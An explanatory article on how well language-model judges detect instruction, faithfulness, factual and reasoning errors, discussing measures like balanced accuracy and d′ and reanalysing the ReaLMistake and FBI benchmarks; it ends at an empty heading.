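# How well language models detect different kinds of error in generated answers

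## What a judge is asked to find, and how its success is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. These models answer questions, summarize documents, write code and operate other software, and make mistakes in all of these tasks. People cannot read everything the models write, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, check it. Under the definition in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the judge receives the material under review and a context, usually a prompt that states the criteria, and uses both to generate an evaluation.

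That evaluation can take several forms. In the simplest, the judge reads one answer and flags it if it finds an error. The judge may instead give a score, say from 1 to 10, and whoever runs the check decides how low a score counts as a flag. Or the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. This works well for ranking models, but the better answer may still be wrong, so Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, asked their judges for a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. In any of these forms, the judge may also receive a reference answer known to be correct. It can then find errors by comparing the two, so its success is weak evidence that it could have found them unaided.

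### Four things to check an answer against

Suppose a user pastes in a notice about an imaginary museum in Lyon: "The museum opened in 1998. It owns 1,200 paintings and displays 700." The user wants exactly three sentences. One should give the opening year and one should work out how many paintings are in storage, both from the notice alone. The last should state a fact about Lyon from general knowledge. The model writes:

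"The museum opened in 1989. It owns 1,200 paintings and displays 700, so 400 are in storage. Lyon is the capital of France. Enjoy your visit!"

Every sentence contains an error, and each error needs a different check.

- The farewell is an **instruction violation**. It makes a fourth sentence where the prompt allows three, and the judge can establish this by reading the prompt and counting.
- The year 1989 is a case of **context unfaithfulness**. The judge has to compare it with the source, meaning the document that the answer is supposed to respect.
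- The claim about the capital is a **factual error**. Neither the prompt nor the notice settles it, so the judge must rely on what it learned in training or look the matter up.
- The figure of 400 is a **reasoning error**. The answer states both numbers correctly and then draws a conclusion that does not follow from them. The check is against the earlier steps.

A true statement can still be unfaithful to its source. If the first sentence had read "The museum, in the city where the Rhône meets the Saône, opened in 1998", it would be true but unfaithful, because the user asked only for what the notice says and the notice does not mention the rivers. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a summary of a news article about the contest for mayor of London. The summary correctly dated the election to 2016,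 but the article never gives the year. Such additions are common in human writing too. Three annotators checked 500 one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written of their own articles. In 76.9% of the summaries, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article, although the researchers presumed the summaries to be true. Maynez and colleagues would accept true additions that improve a summary, but they report no consensus on this. Whether a judge is right to flag "2016" therefore depends on what the user asked for.

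Researchers also use terms inconsistently. Many use "hallucination" for some or all of these errors. *HAD* (2025) classes ignored instructions and internal contradictions under "faithfulness", along with departures from a source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some researchers measure "factuality" against the source, which removes the distinction between factual errors and unfaithful ones. Two studies of "faithfulness" may therefore have tested for different kinds of error.

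### Omission and commission

All four errors in the museum answer are things the model wrote, but an answer can also go wrong by leaving something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies notes of medical consultations and distinguishes omissions, which remove a fact from the note, from commissions, which add or alter one. These two categories overlap with the other four.

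| Checked against | Commission | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A fourth sentence where the user allowed three | No sentence about Lyon |
| The source | The wrong opening year | A summary that drops the document's main warning |
| The world | Lyon as the capital of France | A list of the Benelux countries without Luxembourg |
| The earlier steps | 1,200 − 700 = 400 | A proof that skips one of the possible cases |

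Omissions are harder to define. A strict definition of unfaithfulness covers only contradictions and additions, so it misses a summary that drops a warning but may contain no unsupported sentence. Kamoi and colleagues use a wider definition, under which an answer must not ignore any part of its context. However, every short text leaves things out, and Fox and colleagues note that a concise clinical note may legitimately omit facts that came up in the consultation. Evaluators must therefore decide what an answer should contain before they can call an omission an error.

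### Natural and planted errors

To test a judge, researchers need answers whose errors they already know. They can collect natural errors, which a model made by itself, or plant errors by altering correct answers.

Natural errors are the ones a judge will encounter in use, but people have to find them first, and they make mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators to compare answers with sometimes very long sources. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six labels for each item. The mix of natural errors also depends on what the models produce. If a judge misses more reasoning errors than factual ones, the cause may be the kind of error, or the reasoning errors may have occurred in longer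 answers.

When researchers plant an error in a correct answer, they know its type and location. The two versions are otherwise identical, so if a judge gives them different verdicts, the error is probably the cause. But planted errors may not resemble real ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a detector on HaluEval, a dataset in which a model wrote wrong answers on request, and it caught 99.3% of the errors in the held-out part. When trained and tested the same way on RAGTruth, a dataset of natural errors, it caught 70.0%. They attribute the gap to differences between made-to-order errors and correct answers that a detector can learn to recognize. A prompted judge without this training caught 87% of the errors in HaluEval and 86% in RAGTruth. On these two datasets, at least, the artificial look of planted errors seems to help a detector trained on them much more than a prompted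 judge.

### The measures

Every test of a judge that flags answers uses four counts: hits (H), the erroneous answers the judge flags; misses (M), the erroneous answers it doesn't flag; false alarms (F), the correct answers it flags; and passes (P), the correct answers it doesn't flag.

| Measure | Formula | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | H / (H + M) | The share of answers the guesser flags |
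| Precision | H / (H + F) | The share of errors in the data |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2H / (2H + F + M) | Depends on both shares |
| False-alarm rate | F / (F + P) | The share of answers the guesser flags |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 | 0.5 |
| Paired score | (pairs with the flawed version rated lower + half of all ties) / all pairs | 0.5 |
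| Flag-rate difference | share of flawed versions flagged − share of their correct twins flagged | 0 |

The last two measures, the paired score and the flag-rate difference, require an unflawed twin of each flawed answer. Fox and colleagues use the paired score. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses the flag-rate difference, because recall alone gives credit to a judge that flags everything. If a judge returns only yes or no, each measure can be calculated from the other. The paired score is (1 + flag-rate difference) / 2, so a difference of 0.7 corresponds to a paired score of 0.85. A judge that gives scores can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if it rates the flawed version 8.0 and the twin 8.5, but flags only answers below 7, it ranks the pair correctly and flags neither. Outside the laboratory, a judge has no twin to compare with,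 so Fox and colleagues treat the paired score as a ceiling on what it could achieve.

Suppose two judges check the same 200 answers, half of them erroneous. Both judges flag 80 of the 100 erroneous answers, so both have a recall of 0.80. Judge A also flags 10 of the 100 correct answers, and Judge B flags 50. A's precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and B's is 80/130, or 0.62. Balanced accuracy is 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B. The judges look equally good on recall alone, even though B wrongly flags half of the correct answers.

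The two judges have different F1 scores here, but F1 also depends on the share of answers that contain errors. The next table varies only that share and keeps each judge's recall and false-alarm rate fixed.

| | Balanced accuracy | F1, 10% errors | F1, 50% errors | F1, 80% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Judge B | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| A judge that flags everything | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

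Judge B's F1 when 80% of the answers contain errors is far higher than Judge A's when 10% do. A judge that flags every answer scores higher than both in the last column.

The same effect appears in published figures. The prompted judge that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested scored an F1 of 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.62 on RAGTruth, and nearly all of that fall comes from the rarity of errors in RAGTruth. Half of the HaluEval answers are erroneous, while the other results for RAGTruth imply a share of about 18% in the part used for testing. The judge's recall, as noted above, hardly changed. Its false-alarm rates, calculated from the same results, were about 24% on HaluEval and 20% on RAGTruth, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.82 on both.

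Precision, the share of a judge's warnings that are right, also depends on how common faults are. This matters to anyone who has to act on the warnings. Ghafouri calculated that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right if 1% of an agent's runs contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing judges by their balanced accuracy, because developers often use a judge to compare the error rates of two models, and the judge shrinks the true gap between them. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's recall and its false-alarm rate, and balanced accuracy rises and falls with that difference. In one of the paper's cases, 83 of 1,000 answers broke a rule. One judge caught 63 of these with 133 false alarms, and another caught 47 with 69. The second judge has a slightly higher F1,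 but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy is a sound choice for comparing models. However, a person who has to look into every flag might still prefer the second judge, since the first finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms.

### Threshold and ability

Balanced accuracy also has a limitation, because it doesn't show how a judge's mistakes divide between missed errors and false alarms. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on answers that were supposed to be faithful to a source. Three of them tied at a balanced accuracy of about 0.826. Of these, pplx missed 31.5% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the faithful ones, jev missed 20.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%, and gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

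Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, explains how this can happen. Imagine that a judge attaches some amount of suspicion to every answer. Erroneous answers attract more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap. The threshold is the amount of suspicion at which the judge flags. Lowering it raises recall and the false-alarm rate together, and leaves untouched the distance between the two ranges, which is the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

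d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here d′ measures the judge's ability and c is the position of its threshold; a higher c means the judge is more reluctant to flag. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, and the formulas assume that both ranges have the same spread. d′ is 2.12 for Judge A and 0.84 for Judge B. If A lowered its threshold until it flagged half of all correct answers, as B does, its recall would rise from 80% to about 98%. Strictness therefore doesn't fully explain B's false alarms; B is also worse at the task. Liu and colleagues' three judges, by contrast, differ mainly in their thresholds. By the same formulas, their d′ values are fairly close, between 1.9 and 2.3, while c ranges from 0.69 for pplx to −0.50 for gpt-6-sol.

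When a judge gives scores, researchers can avoid the assumption about spread by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends this area as a measure of ability that needs no assumption about the shape of the ranges. The area equals the chance that the judge scores a random erroneous answer as worse than a random correct one, so 0.5 again means the judge does no better than a coin flip.

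Small changes in presentation can greatly shift a judge's threshold for reporting an error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five judges review an assistant's restaurant recommendations. They kept the recommendations and the content of the evidence fixed, but varied how detailed an account the assistant gave of checking its work and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. As the account grew more detailed, one judge's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while recall across all five judges rose from 99.3% to 100%. The researchers interpret this as a shift of threshold. The judges clearly became readier to report errors, but recall had almost no room to improve, so the figures cannot rule out that they also became somewhat less able to tell errors from non-errors.

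Fox and colleagues ran two prompts on 300 clinical texts that physicians had labeled, 156 with an error and 144 without. The prompts were identical except that one also told the judge to check for completeness. That addition raised recall from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. The areas under the curve for the two prompts were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.81, and with thresholds set to allow 10% false alarms, both caught the same share of errors.

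## Natural errors in three tasks: the ReaLMistake benchmark

A judge's threshold may also shift with the kind of error it has to find, and recall alone would then make some kinds look harder to detect than they are. ReaLMistake, a benchmark that Kamoi and colleagues built in early 2024, contains 900 answers that two language models wrote in three tasks. Experts labeled each answer as erroneous or correct. One of the best judges of the time caught 60% of GPT-4's errors in one task and only 12–13% in the other two. The models are long out of date, but the published figures are detailed enough to separate a judge's threshold from its ability, at least roughly.

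Kamoi and colleagues thought every earlier benchmark had some shortcoming. Some used tasks like summarization, where people disagree about whether a summary covers the important points, so it's unclear whether a judge was wrong to flag one. Others used tasks with clear answers that few people need a language model for, such as sorting words. Still others covered only one kind of error or relied on planted errors. The team wanted natural errors of several kinds that careful readers would agree on. They also wanted tasks that GPT-4 would often fail but whose answers a person with high-school math and access to Wikipedia could check.

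### Three tasks that provoke errors

In the math-writing task, a model writes a word problem and solves it, following a list of requirements. Some requirements are the same in every prompt; for example, the problem must be answerable and must not contain unnecessary information. Others are specific to the prompt. One prompt required a problem about relative speed on a circular track, a solution that rounds to the nearest whole number, and the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour". GPT-4 included the phrase, made the track 400 meters long and asked how far Marla runs in 2.5 hours. Its solution, 32 kilometers, is correct. But the problem doesn't involve relative speed and needs no rounding, so the experts labeled the answer an instruction violation.

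The claim-checking task gives a model a sentence from Wikipedia and extracts from the web pages that the sentence cites. The model has to check every piece of information in the sentence against the extracts and then give a verdict. According to one sentence, the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes, England, and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. The evidence was a BBC report that Adams, a former captain of the Widnes team, had died at 65, but it didn't mention where he was born or where he died. GPT-4 wrote that the evidence confirmed the birth in Widnes, did not check the age, and concluded that it was unclear whether the evidence supported the claim. Under the rules in the prompt, the verdict should have been "not supported".

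In the answerability task, a model must answer a factual question from memory, or call it unanswerable if it contains a false statement or requires knowledge from after a given date. To make questions with false statements, the researchers had GPT-4 add a true detail to an existing question and then alter that detail slightly. An invented example is "Which river flows through the city whose Eiffel Tower opened in 1899?" The tower opened in 1889, so a model that just replies "the Seine" has made an error. The error counts as natural because the model made it without being told to, even though the researchers planted the false detail in the question.

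The June 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0613) supplied 140 answers per task, and Meta's Llama 2 70B supplied 160. About 62% of GPT-4's answers and 80% of Llama's contained an error. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labeling the answers, and a second person verified each label. They discarded 3.8% of the cases as ambiguous or as containing other kinds of mistake. To see how well people agree on these errors, the team had experts judge about 35 answers from each of the six pairings of model and task. The experts' average F1 was 95.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, so people who read carefully can find nearly all of these errors.

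Each task involves more than one kind of error. The next table shows the errors the experts found in GPT-4's answers, with the published percentages converted to counts. An answer can contain more than one kind.

| Task | Erroneous answers (of 140) | With a reasoning error | With the task's other main kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math writing | 87 | 35 | 80 (instruction violation) |
| Claim checking | 88 | 36 | 63 (context unfaithfulness) |
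| Answerability | 87 | 31 | 57 (factual error) |

In the math-writing task, 28 of the 87 erroneous answers must have contained both an instruction violation and a reasoning error, which leaves only 7 with a reasoning error alone. A judge could have caught the other 80 without checking any of the mathematics. High recall in this task is therefore mainly evidence that a judge can detect instruction violations.

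The labels also don't always match the errors they cover. Under the annotation guidelines, skipping part of the claim to be checked counts as context unfaithfulness, although it is an omission. Overlooking a false detail in a question usually counts as a factual error, even if everything the answer states is true. The experts also did not always apply the guidelines literally. GPT-4's answer about Mick Adams misread the evidence and skipped his age. The guidelines list both errors under context unfaithfulness, but the experts labeled the answer "instruction-following" and "reasoning correctness".

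Kamoi and colleagues report detection rates only by task. They released the judges' outputs with the labels, so other researchers could calculate rates by category, but the overlaps and loose labels would make those rates approximate too.

### What the judges caught

Twelve models served as judges in February and March 2024. Each read the original prompt and the answer, without a reference answer, then wrote an explanation and gave a verdict. All three tasks used the same instructions, which told the judge to check whether the answer followed "all instructions and requirements in the model input". The instructions did not mention facts, evidence or logic. They suit the math-writing task, where the prompt lists each requirement. In the other two tasks, the judge had to work out that a misread line of evidence or an overlooked false detail also breaks the requirements. Some of the difference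 between tasks may come from these instructions.

The table gives recall, then precision, in percent, on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4-0125 is the January 2024 version, and Claude 3 Opus was Anthropic's strongest model at the time. The random baseline flags answers at the same rate as errors occur.

| Judge | Math writing | Claim checking | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 59.5 / 88.9 | 11.9 / 95.0 | 12.6 / 88.2 |
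| GPT-4-0613 | 48.0 / 94.4 | 6.8 / 100.0 | 11.5 / 79.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9 / 94.9 | 38.6 / 78.2 | 26.4 / 74.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.3 / 73.0 | 83.2 / 62.4 | 79.3 / 65.2 |
| Random baseline | 62.1 / 62.1 | 62.9 / 62.9 | 62.1 / 62.1 |
| Human experts | 81.8 / 100.0 | 95.5 / 95.5 | 86.4 / 95.0 |

Kamoi and colleagues point out that many judges had a lower F1 than the random baseline, but this comparison is misleading when more than 60% of the answers contain errors. In the claim-checking task, GPT-4-0125 had an F1 of 20.8, against 62.9 for the random baseline, yet 95% of the answers it flagged did contain errors, compared with 63% for random flags. Llama 2 70B had the highest F1 of any judge in this task, 69.9, though its flags were no more reliable than random ones. It flagged 83% of the erroneous answers and, judging from the published figures, about 85% of the correct ones.

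Stronger models tended to flag fewer errors. Kamoi and colleagues compared each judge's results with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On GPT-4's answers, judges with higher ratings tended to have higher precision in all three tasks, but lower recall in claim checking and answerability (correlations of −0.66 and −0.67). In math writing, rating and recall were almost unrelated (0.12). On a poster about the benchmark, Kamoi and colleagues describe strong models as "conservative about detecting mistakes", meaning that they have high thresholds.

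Reluctance to flag errors was not always a sign of skill, though. In the answerability task, the larger of the two Qwen 1.5 models tested, both from Alibaba, caught 9% of the errors, while the smaller caught 54%. The larger model's precision was only 55%, below the 62% expected from flagging at random. Newer models are not necessarily reluctant to flag, either. In the 2026 test by Liu and colleagues, which used a different dataset and so is not directly comparable, gpt-6-sol had a low threshold and wrongly flagged many faithful answers.

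### How much of the gap is a matter of threshold

To separate threshold from ability, one needs the false-alarm rate. Kamoi and colleagues do not report it, but it follows from recall, precision and the share of errors. What follows is an approximate calculation made for this reference. GPT-4-0125 caught 59.5% of the 87 erroneous answers in the math-writing task, or about 52. Since 88.9% of its flags were right, it must have raised about 58 in all, some 6 or 7 of them on the 53 correct answers. That is a false-alarm rate of about 12%. In general, with s for the share of answers that contain errors:

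false-alarm rate = recall × [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

I calculated the figures below using the previous section's formulas for d′ (ability) and c (threshold). The last column shows each judge's estimated recall if its threshold allowed 12% false alarms in every task, which was GPT-4-0125's rate in math writing.

| Judge and task | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Recall at 12% false alarms |
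|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125, math writing | 60% | 12% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 60% |
| GPT-4-0125, claim checking | 12% | 1% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 48% |
| GPT-4-0125, answerability | 13% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus, math writing | 36% | 3% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus, claim checking | 39% | 18% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 29% |
| Claude 3 Opus, answerability | 26% | 15% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 23% |

Much of the gap in GPT-4-0125's recall between tasks comes from how readily it flagged answers as wrong. It caught five times as many errors in math writing as in claim checking, but it was also about ten times as likely to flag a correct answer. If the false-alarm rates were equal, the recall gap between these two tasks would shrink from 48 percentage points to about 11. The gap between math writing and answerability would shrink only by about half, from 47 points to 25, so GPT-4-0125 seems to have been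 worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in answerability than in math writing.

Claude 3 Opus shows the opposite pattern. Its recall was almost the same in math writing and claim checking, but it flagged far more correct answers in claim checking, and its d′ there was less than half as high. Its recall stayed similar despite this lower ability because it flagged answers more readily in claim checking. By d′, both judges were best at math writing, where most errors are instruction violations, and worst at answerability.

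These estimates assume normal curves with equal spread, which nobody has checked for ReaLMistake. They also treat the published recall and precision as the results of a single prompt, although both are averages over four versions of the judge's prompt. Calculating the false-alarm rates from the paper's accuracy figures instead of the averaged precision changes no d′ in the table by more than about 0.2.

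The small number of false alarms is a bigger problem. GPT-4-0125 judged 52 correct claim-checking answers with four prompts each, and according to the accuracy figures it raised only 3 false alarms in those 208 verdicts. With one false alarm, its d′ in that task would be about 1.4, the same as in math writing; with six, it would be about 0.7. The judge's threshold clearly differed between the two tasks, but it is unclear whether the judge was really worse at claim checking. The contrast is firmer for Claude 3 Opus, because it raised about 42 false alarms in claim checking and 10 in math writing, out of about 210 verdicts in each.

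GPT-4-0125 also caught many more of Llama 2 70B's errors than of GPT-4's. It caught 87% of Llama 2 70B's errors in math writing, 55% in claim checking and 62% in answerability.

- In claim checking, the false-alarm rate rose along with recall, from 1% to about 18%, and d′ stayed at about 1. GPT-4-0125 flagged Llama's answers more readily whether or not they contained errors. The formulas cannot show whether it applied a lower threshold or whether Llama's answers simply looked more suspicious throughout.
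- In answerability, the false-alarm rate barely moved, from 3% to about 4%, and d′ rose from 0.8 to 2.0. Here GPT-4-0125 really was better at telling Llama's good answers from its bad ones.

Answerability probably improved partly because Llama's bad answers had more wrong with them. The experts found reasoning errors in 48% of its answers in that task, compared with 22% of GPT-4's, so a judge had more chances to notice something. Answerability was the hardest of the three tasks with GPT-4's answers, but with Llama's it was about as easy as math writing, where d′ was 2.1. ReaLMistake therefore does not support a fixed ranking of error types by difficulty.

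### Attempts to improve the judges

Kamoi and colleagues tested two wordings of the judge's instructions, both with the same definition of an error. Asking judges to "detect errors" gave an average recall about 17 percentage points higher than asking them to evaluate whether the answer was valid. Changing the order in which the prompt listed the two possible verdicts shifted average recall by 16 points with one wording and 27 with the other, although the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about which order raised it. Precision showed no consistent trend in either comparison.

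These effects varied greatly between models and were small for GPT-4 and Claude 3, whose problem was low recall. Most of the judges that responded strongly were weaker models, which already raised too many false alarms.

The team also wrote steps for the judge to follow, including an instruction to comment on every requirement. These steps raised Claude 3 Opus's recall on GPT-4's answers by 20 points in math writing but lowered it by 32 points in claim checking. GPT-4-0125's recall changed by less than 5 points in every task.

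Voting did not help either. The researchers took the majority of twelve verdicts, one from each of Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B under each of the four prompts. On GPT-4's answers, the majority caught 25% of the errors in math writing, 28% in claim checking and 17% in answerability, while Llama 2 70B alone had caught at least 75% in each. The other two models rarely flagged anything, so they usually outvoted Llama. In claim checking, Llama's extra flags were no better than random, so losing them mattered little. The majority's flags were no better there either, since 62.5% of the answers it flagged contained errors, compared with 62.9% of all answers.

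Self-consistency is a related method in which one judge gives several verdicts on the same answer, generated with some randomness, and the majority verdict counts. Kamoi and colleagues tested this with five verdicts on 50 answers per task. GPT-4-0125's recall rose from 66% to 76% in math writing and from 13% to 16% in claim checking, but fell from 14% to 11% in answerability. With so few answers, even the ten-point gain is only weak evidence of an improvement. Repetition should help most when a judge's verdicts on the same answer vary. If the judge passes a faulty answer nearly every time, the majority verdict will usually pass it too.

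Even the recall figures may overstate how well the judges detect errors, because they count a flag as a success regardless of the judge's reason. Kamoi and colleagues read five judges' explanations for 20 of GPT-4's answers in each task. The explanations from GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus were relatively good, though still sometimes wrong, especially in math writing. The three open models often gave a wrong explanation for a correct verdict.

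Llama 2 70B, for example, correctly flagged the problem about Marla's laps as containing an error. But its explanation missed the missing relative speed and rounding, and changed the correct distance of 32 kilometers to 3.2. The stronger judges GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus also missed an error. Both flagged the answer about Mick Adams for its wrong verdict but accepted its false statement that the evidence gave Widnes as his birthplace. A developer who used their explanations to correct the answer would have fixed the verdict but not the misreading of the evidence.

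## Planted errors in facts, instructions, reasoning and writing: the FBI checklist

Many of ReaLMistake's answers contain several errors, so when a judge flags an answer, it is often unclear which error the judge detected. Planting a single known error removes most of that doubt. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) took good answers, damaged each in one particular way and checked whether judges detected the drop in quality. They named the benchmark FBI, after "finding blind spots" and "interpretable". Newer models have since replaced all of its 2024 judges, so the scores are out of date. But the study tested 22 kinds of error in the same way, and later researchers have built on its design.

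### Building the test

The researchers gathered about 500 prompts and sorted them into four families: facts, instructions, reasoning and long-form writing. GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered every prompt. It then rewrote its answers to introduce a specified kind of error and explained what it had changed.

| Family | Flawed answers | Kinds of error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
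| Facts | 483 | 6 | "1987" becomes "1887" |
| Instructions | 379 | 5 | The answer does less than the prompt explicitly requests |
| Reasoning | 494 | 5 | πr² becomes 2πr in a calculation |
| Writing | 528 | 6 | "This is good" becomes "This are good" |

One prompt asks for a four-line poem containing the words "peace", "sky", "race" and "ground". Dropping a line from the poem would be a "do less" error.

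GPT-4-Turbo did not always plant the intended error, and sometimes described a mistake in its explanation but left the answer unchanged. Seventeen graduate students therefore compared the altered answers with the originals, and accepted an error only if they thought it should lower the score. The alterations they considered harmless went into a control set of 516 answers, along with paraphrases of the original answers by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the 2,400 answers in total, a good judge should mark down the 1,884 flawed ones and treat the 516 controls like the originals.

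### Three meanings of "missed"

Doddapaneni and colleagues used their judges in three ways, and counted a missed error differently in each.

- **Scoring a single answer.** The judge scores both versions separately, and misses the error if the altered one doesn't get a lower score.
- **Comparing two answers.** The judge compares the versions twice, once in each order, and misses the error unless it picks the original both times.
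- **Scoring with a reference answer.** The original serves as the reference, and the judge misses the error only if it gives the altered version full marks.

The rule for references is lenient because a score of 9 out of 10 counts as a catch, even from a judge that gives almost everything a 9. The rule for comparisons is strict, since a tie counts as a miss. GPT-4-Turbo explained its verdicts in all three cases, and in the comparisons it also had criteria and detailed rules. These are its results in percent.

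| Way of judging | Writing errors missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless changes that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 29 |
| Two answers | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 28 |
| With a reference | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 37 |

The comparison results understate how well GPT-4-Turbo detects errors. It was counted as missing 64% of the writing errors, but in those cases it either declared a tie or changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. It never preferred the flawed version in both orders. Counting each such case as half a success gives paired scores of roughly 0.68 for writing, 0.79 for facts, 0.61 for instructions and 0.84 for reasoning.

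Instruction errors have the lowest detection rate partly because of one type, in which the answer makes an unwarranted assumption about what the user wants. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the flawed version in 65 of those 81 pairs, but in only 6 of the other 1,803. It may have rated the added assumptions as helpful, whereas the students counted them as errors.

Doddapaneni and colleagues also found that a scoring guide made GPT-4-Turbo miss more errors when it scored single answers. With the guide, it missed 85% of errors in writing, 73% in facts, 80% in following instructions and 33% in reasoning. However, the share of harmless changes that affected its score fell from 29% to 4%. The guide used a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room to mark down a small mistake. It mostly made the judge less likely to change its score, whether or not the answer contained an error.

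### What a reference answer adds

With a reference, GPT-4-Turbo's miss rate fell by 43 percentage points for facts and by only 8 for instructions. The control set makes the contrast sharper, because the reference also made the judge more likely to mark down harmless changes. Subtracting the share of harmless changes that affected the verdict from the share of errors caught gives a rough version of the flag-rate difference:

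| GPT-4-Turbo | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| With a reference | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

On this estimate, the reference tripled the judge's ability to pick out factual errors but did not help it pick out errors in following instructions. A reference didn't help Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions either. Its catch rate for those errors rose from 46% to 83%, but the share of harmless changes it marked down also rose, from 29% to 67%, so the difference between the two rates stayed at about 0.16.

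The estimates are rough because the harmless answers are not matched to the flawed ones and a paraphrase changes far more words than a wrong date does. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a reference gives the judge the correct date, which it might otherwise lack. When the error is a broken instruction, the standard is already in the prompt, and the reference shows only one of many ways to meet it.

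### Llama 3's misleading success

Meta's Llama 3 70B rarely gave full marks, even to very good answers, which made it seem by far the best judge when it had a reference. It caught at least 95% of the errors in every family, but it also marked down 87% of the harmlessly changed answers in the control set. Doddapaneni and colleagues ran the control set after they were surprised by its results and read some of its verdicts. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge marked below full marks.

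| Judge, with a reference | Writing errors | Factual errors | Instruction errors | Reasoning errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74 | 89 | 51 | 96 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75 | 93 | 83 | 97 | 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 99 | 95 | 95 | 87 |
| Prometheus 2 | 49 | 38 | 47 | 88 | 62 |

Llama 3 marked down 87% of the harmless changes, so a deduction from it is little evidence of an error. Its deductions were also small. It gave more than half of the answers with factual errors a 9 out of 10 and scored only 20% of them below 8, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 53% below 8. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to evaluate answers, marked down harmless changes more often than factual errors.

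The same problem appears in *C2-Faith* (2026), a later test of judges on step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, but it also wrongly flagged 29.6% of the unaltered reasoning chains.

### Individual kinds of error

The averages for each family hide large differences. These are some of GPT-4-Turbo's miss rates, in percent:

| Kind of error | Single answer | With a reference |
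|---|---|---|
| Fact altered or false fact added (five kinds) | 52 | 4 |
| Fact removed | 64 | 52 |
| Doing less than the prompt asks | 43 | 32 |
| Doing more than the prompt asks | 38 | 44 |
| Ignoring a required format | 58 | 43 |
| Ignoring a required sequence | 59 | 80 |
| Calculation error | 23 | 4 |
| Wrong final answer after a correct solution | 44 | 1 |
| Incoherent text | 10 | 2 |
| Spelling error | 80 | 14 |

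With a reference, GPT-4-Turbo missed almost none of the altered facts, but it still gave full marks to 36 of the 69 answers with a fact removed, even though the reference contained the missing fact. The judge may have checked each statement in the answer against the reference without checking whether the answer included everything in the reference. Or it may have detected the omission but treated it as unimportant, although the students had accepted only removals they believed deserved a penalty. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found a similar difference with newer judges. They caught most of the false findings that researchers had planted in radiology reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one.

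Doing less than the prompt asks is also an omission, but GPT-4-Turbo caught it more often than format violations. The prompt states what the answer should contain, so the judge can check the answer against it. Which kind is harder to catch depends on how the judge works. With the scoring guide, GPT-4-Turbo caught only 8 of the 100 "do less" errors, down from 57, but 26 of the 99 format violations.

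GPT-4-Turbo missed 44% of wrong final answers, about twice its miss rate for errors in the calculation itself. This is surprising because these answers contradict themselves, keeping the correct worked solution and changing only the result reported at the end. Perhaps the model judged them mainly by the worked solution and gave little weight to the last line.

### Errors named but not scored

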